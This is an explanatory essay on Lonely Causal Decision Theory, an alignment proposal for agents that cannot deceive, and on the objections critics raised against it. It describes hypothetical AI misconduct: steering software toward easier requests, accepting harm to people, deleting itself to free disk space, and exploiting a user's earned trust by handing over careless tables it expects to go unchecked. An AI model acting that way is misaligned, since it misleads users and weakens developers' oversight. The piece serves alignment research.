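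What the assistant models as an agent matters when a user's requests reach it through other software. Suppose a scheduling program reads the assistant's reports and decides what to ask for next on the user's behalf. If the assistant models the program as an agent, it sees no benefit in steering the program. If it models the program as a mechanism, it can steer the program towards easier requests without influencing anything it models as an agent, so LCDT doesn't rule this out. If the assistant models too many things as agents, it calculates that it can affect hardly anything.

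### Plans that avoid people

An LCDT agent can still make long plans as long as they don't depend on changing anyone's decisions. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to continue the work. It assumes that its current action won't affect its later decisions, but it may still think it will probably continue.

We can apply this to the earlier example in which the assistant attaches a spreadsheet to its explanation of the overspending. The spreadsheet lowers the present score by 0.1 and raises the score of the monthly plan by 0.2 if the assistant later uses it. Suppose the user is certain to ask for the plan. If the assistant gives a prior probability of u to using the spreadsheet, attaching it is worth

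0.2u − 0.1

so the assistant attaches it when u is above one half.

The prior didn't affect the answers in Shimi and Hubinger's benchmark, but here it determines whether the agent plans ahead at all. A commenter argued that an agent that expects to do nothing after the present moment won't start a multi-step plan, gather information or think a problem through. An agent that expects to keep making decisions as it does now can do all of these, the commenter added, but it can also pursue long-term plans that nobody wants. Shimi agreed and did not know where the prior should come from.

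### The burned kite

Collman also argued that the agent's altered model contradicts itself. Suppose an LCDT agent can either remark on the weather or burn a person's kite, and the person can then move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. Before deciding, the agent gives itself a 10% chance of burning the kite, so it gives the person a 90% chance of still being able to fly it. When it considers burning the kite, it must keep that 90% estimate, even though the person can't fly a burned kite.

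Collman saw two ways to interpret this. Either the agent believes that its attempt to burn the kite will do nothing, or it is almost certain that the kite is gone and also fairly certain that the person is flying it. The problem is general, because nearly every action changes what somebody can do later. For example, an assistant that can cancel all of a user's subscriptions may expect that, even after it cancels them, the user will ask for a list of subscriptions to cancel and it will get a good score for writing one.

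Holtman replied that a causal model will always calculate a score, even in a strange world. In this one, the person might mime flying a kite while holding a string attached to nothing. But Holtman warned that a strange enough model could lead the agent to useless or dangerous choices. Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction because it arises only while the agent is deciding and doesn't affect what it learns.

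Collman tried to repair the model by treating the person's available options as part of the person, so the agent assumes it can't change those either. This removes the contradiction, but the agent then expects most of its actions to achieve very little.

Collman's other concern was that the agent would accept any amount of harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere, if the harm affected its goal only through their decisions. It might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes that its later self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger thought this acceptable because the agent would behave this way during training, where developers could see and correct it. He saw LCDT as a way to make an agent's bad behaviour visible, not to make the agent good. Collman agreed that LCDT would prevent deception but doubted that developers could find an LCDT agent that behaved acceptably even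 in training.

### Learning outside the decision rule

LCDT specifies how an agent should choose once it has a causal model, but not how to build that model. According to Shimi, the agent first uses everything it knows to build the model and only then makes the cuts. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover learning.

An LCDT agent would have trouble directing its own learning. What it learns today can improve its results only by changing its later decisions, and it assumes that its current choice can't affect those. If studying a user's accounts and writing a table were separate decisions, the agent would have no reason to study the accounts first. A developer could avoid this problem by treating both as one decision, or by leaving the learning to ordinary training.

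But ordinary training doesn't follow LCDT. Suppose two versions of an assistant both follow LCDT perfectly when choosing their answers, but one represents users as agents and the other represents them as mechanisms. The second can work out how to raise its score by influencing users, so training on those scores may favour it.

Hubinger argues that an agent that follows LCDT won't choose to abandon it, because the agent believes that modifying itself can't change its later decisions. This belief removes one motive for self-modification, but it doesn't stop developers or further training from changing the agent, or make the agent resist a change that happens to weaken LCDT.

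### Holtman's comparison with counterfactual planning

Holtman places LCDT in a broader family of designs called counterfactual planners. Such an agent has a model of how the world works and edits it to make a second, deliberately inaccurate model. It finds the best action in the edited model and takes that action in the real world. In an LCDT agent's edited model, other agents don't react to what it does. Holtman connects this to Everitt and colleagues' work on control incentives and to Soares and colleagues' work on indifference, since the edit removes any benefit from controlling other agents' decisions.

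Holtman used a football example to argue that an LCDT agent could still exploit people. The agent must kick left or right and kicks better to the left, while the goalkeeper has to dive before seeing the kick. Holtman first thought that LCDT would change how the agent models the goalkeeper, but other commenters pointed out that the kick can't affect a dive the goalkeeper has already chosen. There is no link to cut, so LCDT gives the same answer as CDT.

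The example works only if the goalkeeper has learned from the agent's earlier kicks. Suppose the agent scores 40% of the time if both go left, 20% if both go right and 90% if they go different ways (again, our numbers). If the agent's record leads the goalkeeper to dive left 80% of the time, kicking left scores 50% of the time and kicking right 76%. The agent kicks right and exploits an expectation it didn't set out to create.

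Holtman suggested that the agent instead assume the goalkeeper expects a random kick. If the goalkeeper is equally likely to dive in either direction, kicking left scores with probability 0.65 and kicking right with probability 0.55, so the agent gains nothing by doing the unexpected. Shimi did not consider the original behaviour deceptive, since the kick openly shows what the agent wants.

A user's trust plays the same role as the goalkeeper's expectation. After a year of accurate tables, the user may check only one in ten. Winning that trust would not have been an LCDT assistant's reason for producing accurate tables. But once the user trusts it, the assistant may calculate that a careless table will probably go unnoticed, and assume that carelessness won't make the user check more often.

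Holtman concluded that LCDT could be a useful part of a safe design but would not suppress all deception. Holtman considered time limits and heavy discounting equally useful and equally imperfect. Holtman's own designs mostly edit the software the agent believes it is running and leave the rest of its world model unchanged, which produces fewer oddities like the invisible kite.

### Imitating people

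Shimi and Hubinger expect LCDT agents to be most useful for simulating people. Their main example is HCH, the idealised person described earlier who can consult many copies of themselves. The agent's goal is to produce the answer that HCH would give. Its success doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to the answer, so the agent still has a motive to answer well under LCDT.

A causal agent with the same goal might tamper with its internal model of HCH, if it can, by making the simulated people always choose the same thing, because they would then be easier to match. An LCDT agent treats the simulated people as agents and sees no benefit in changing them. Similarly, an LCDT assistant that aims to write what a careful bookkeeper would write has no motive to simplify its model of the bookkeeper. It can still ask which accounts to include, because a careful bookkeeper would ask.

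Collman objected that a good simulation of a person may itself be an agent. If it responds to every situation as the person would, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count as one. The LCDT agent would then assume it couldn't affect the simulation's decisions, and would make bad choices about how to build and adjust it. Hubinger called this a real concern. The agent would have to simulate people without using anything that counts as an agent. This might be safer, but there might be no efficient way to do it.

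By November 2021, Hubinger was treating LCDT mainly as a proof of concept. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, he argued that it shows an agent can purely imitate a target without acquiring a motive to deceive. But he doubted that the final solution would look much like LCDT, because specifying what an agent is makes the design too complicated. He expected a better solution to use the kind of goal about output described earlier. An agent with that goal would have to identify only itself, not every other agent, and would edit the task file only if the person it imitates would do so. Collman replied that LCDT probably does remove the intended incentives but seemed "too broken to do anything useful".

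Hubinger returned to the idea with Jermyn and colleagues in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers LCDT as a way to make a predictor ignore how its predictions affect other agents. They think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a model learns. Path-specific objectives are easier to train for, because developers build the cuts into the training score. Developers would still have to check whether the trained assistant makes the same cuts when it decides what to tell a user.
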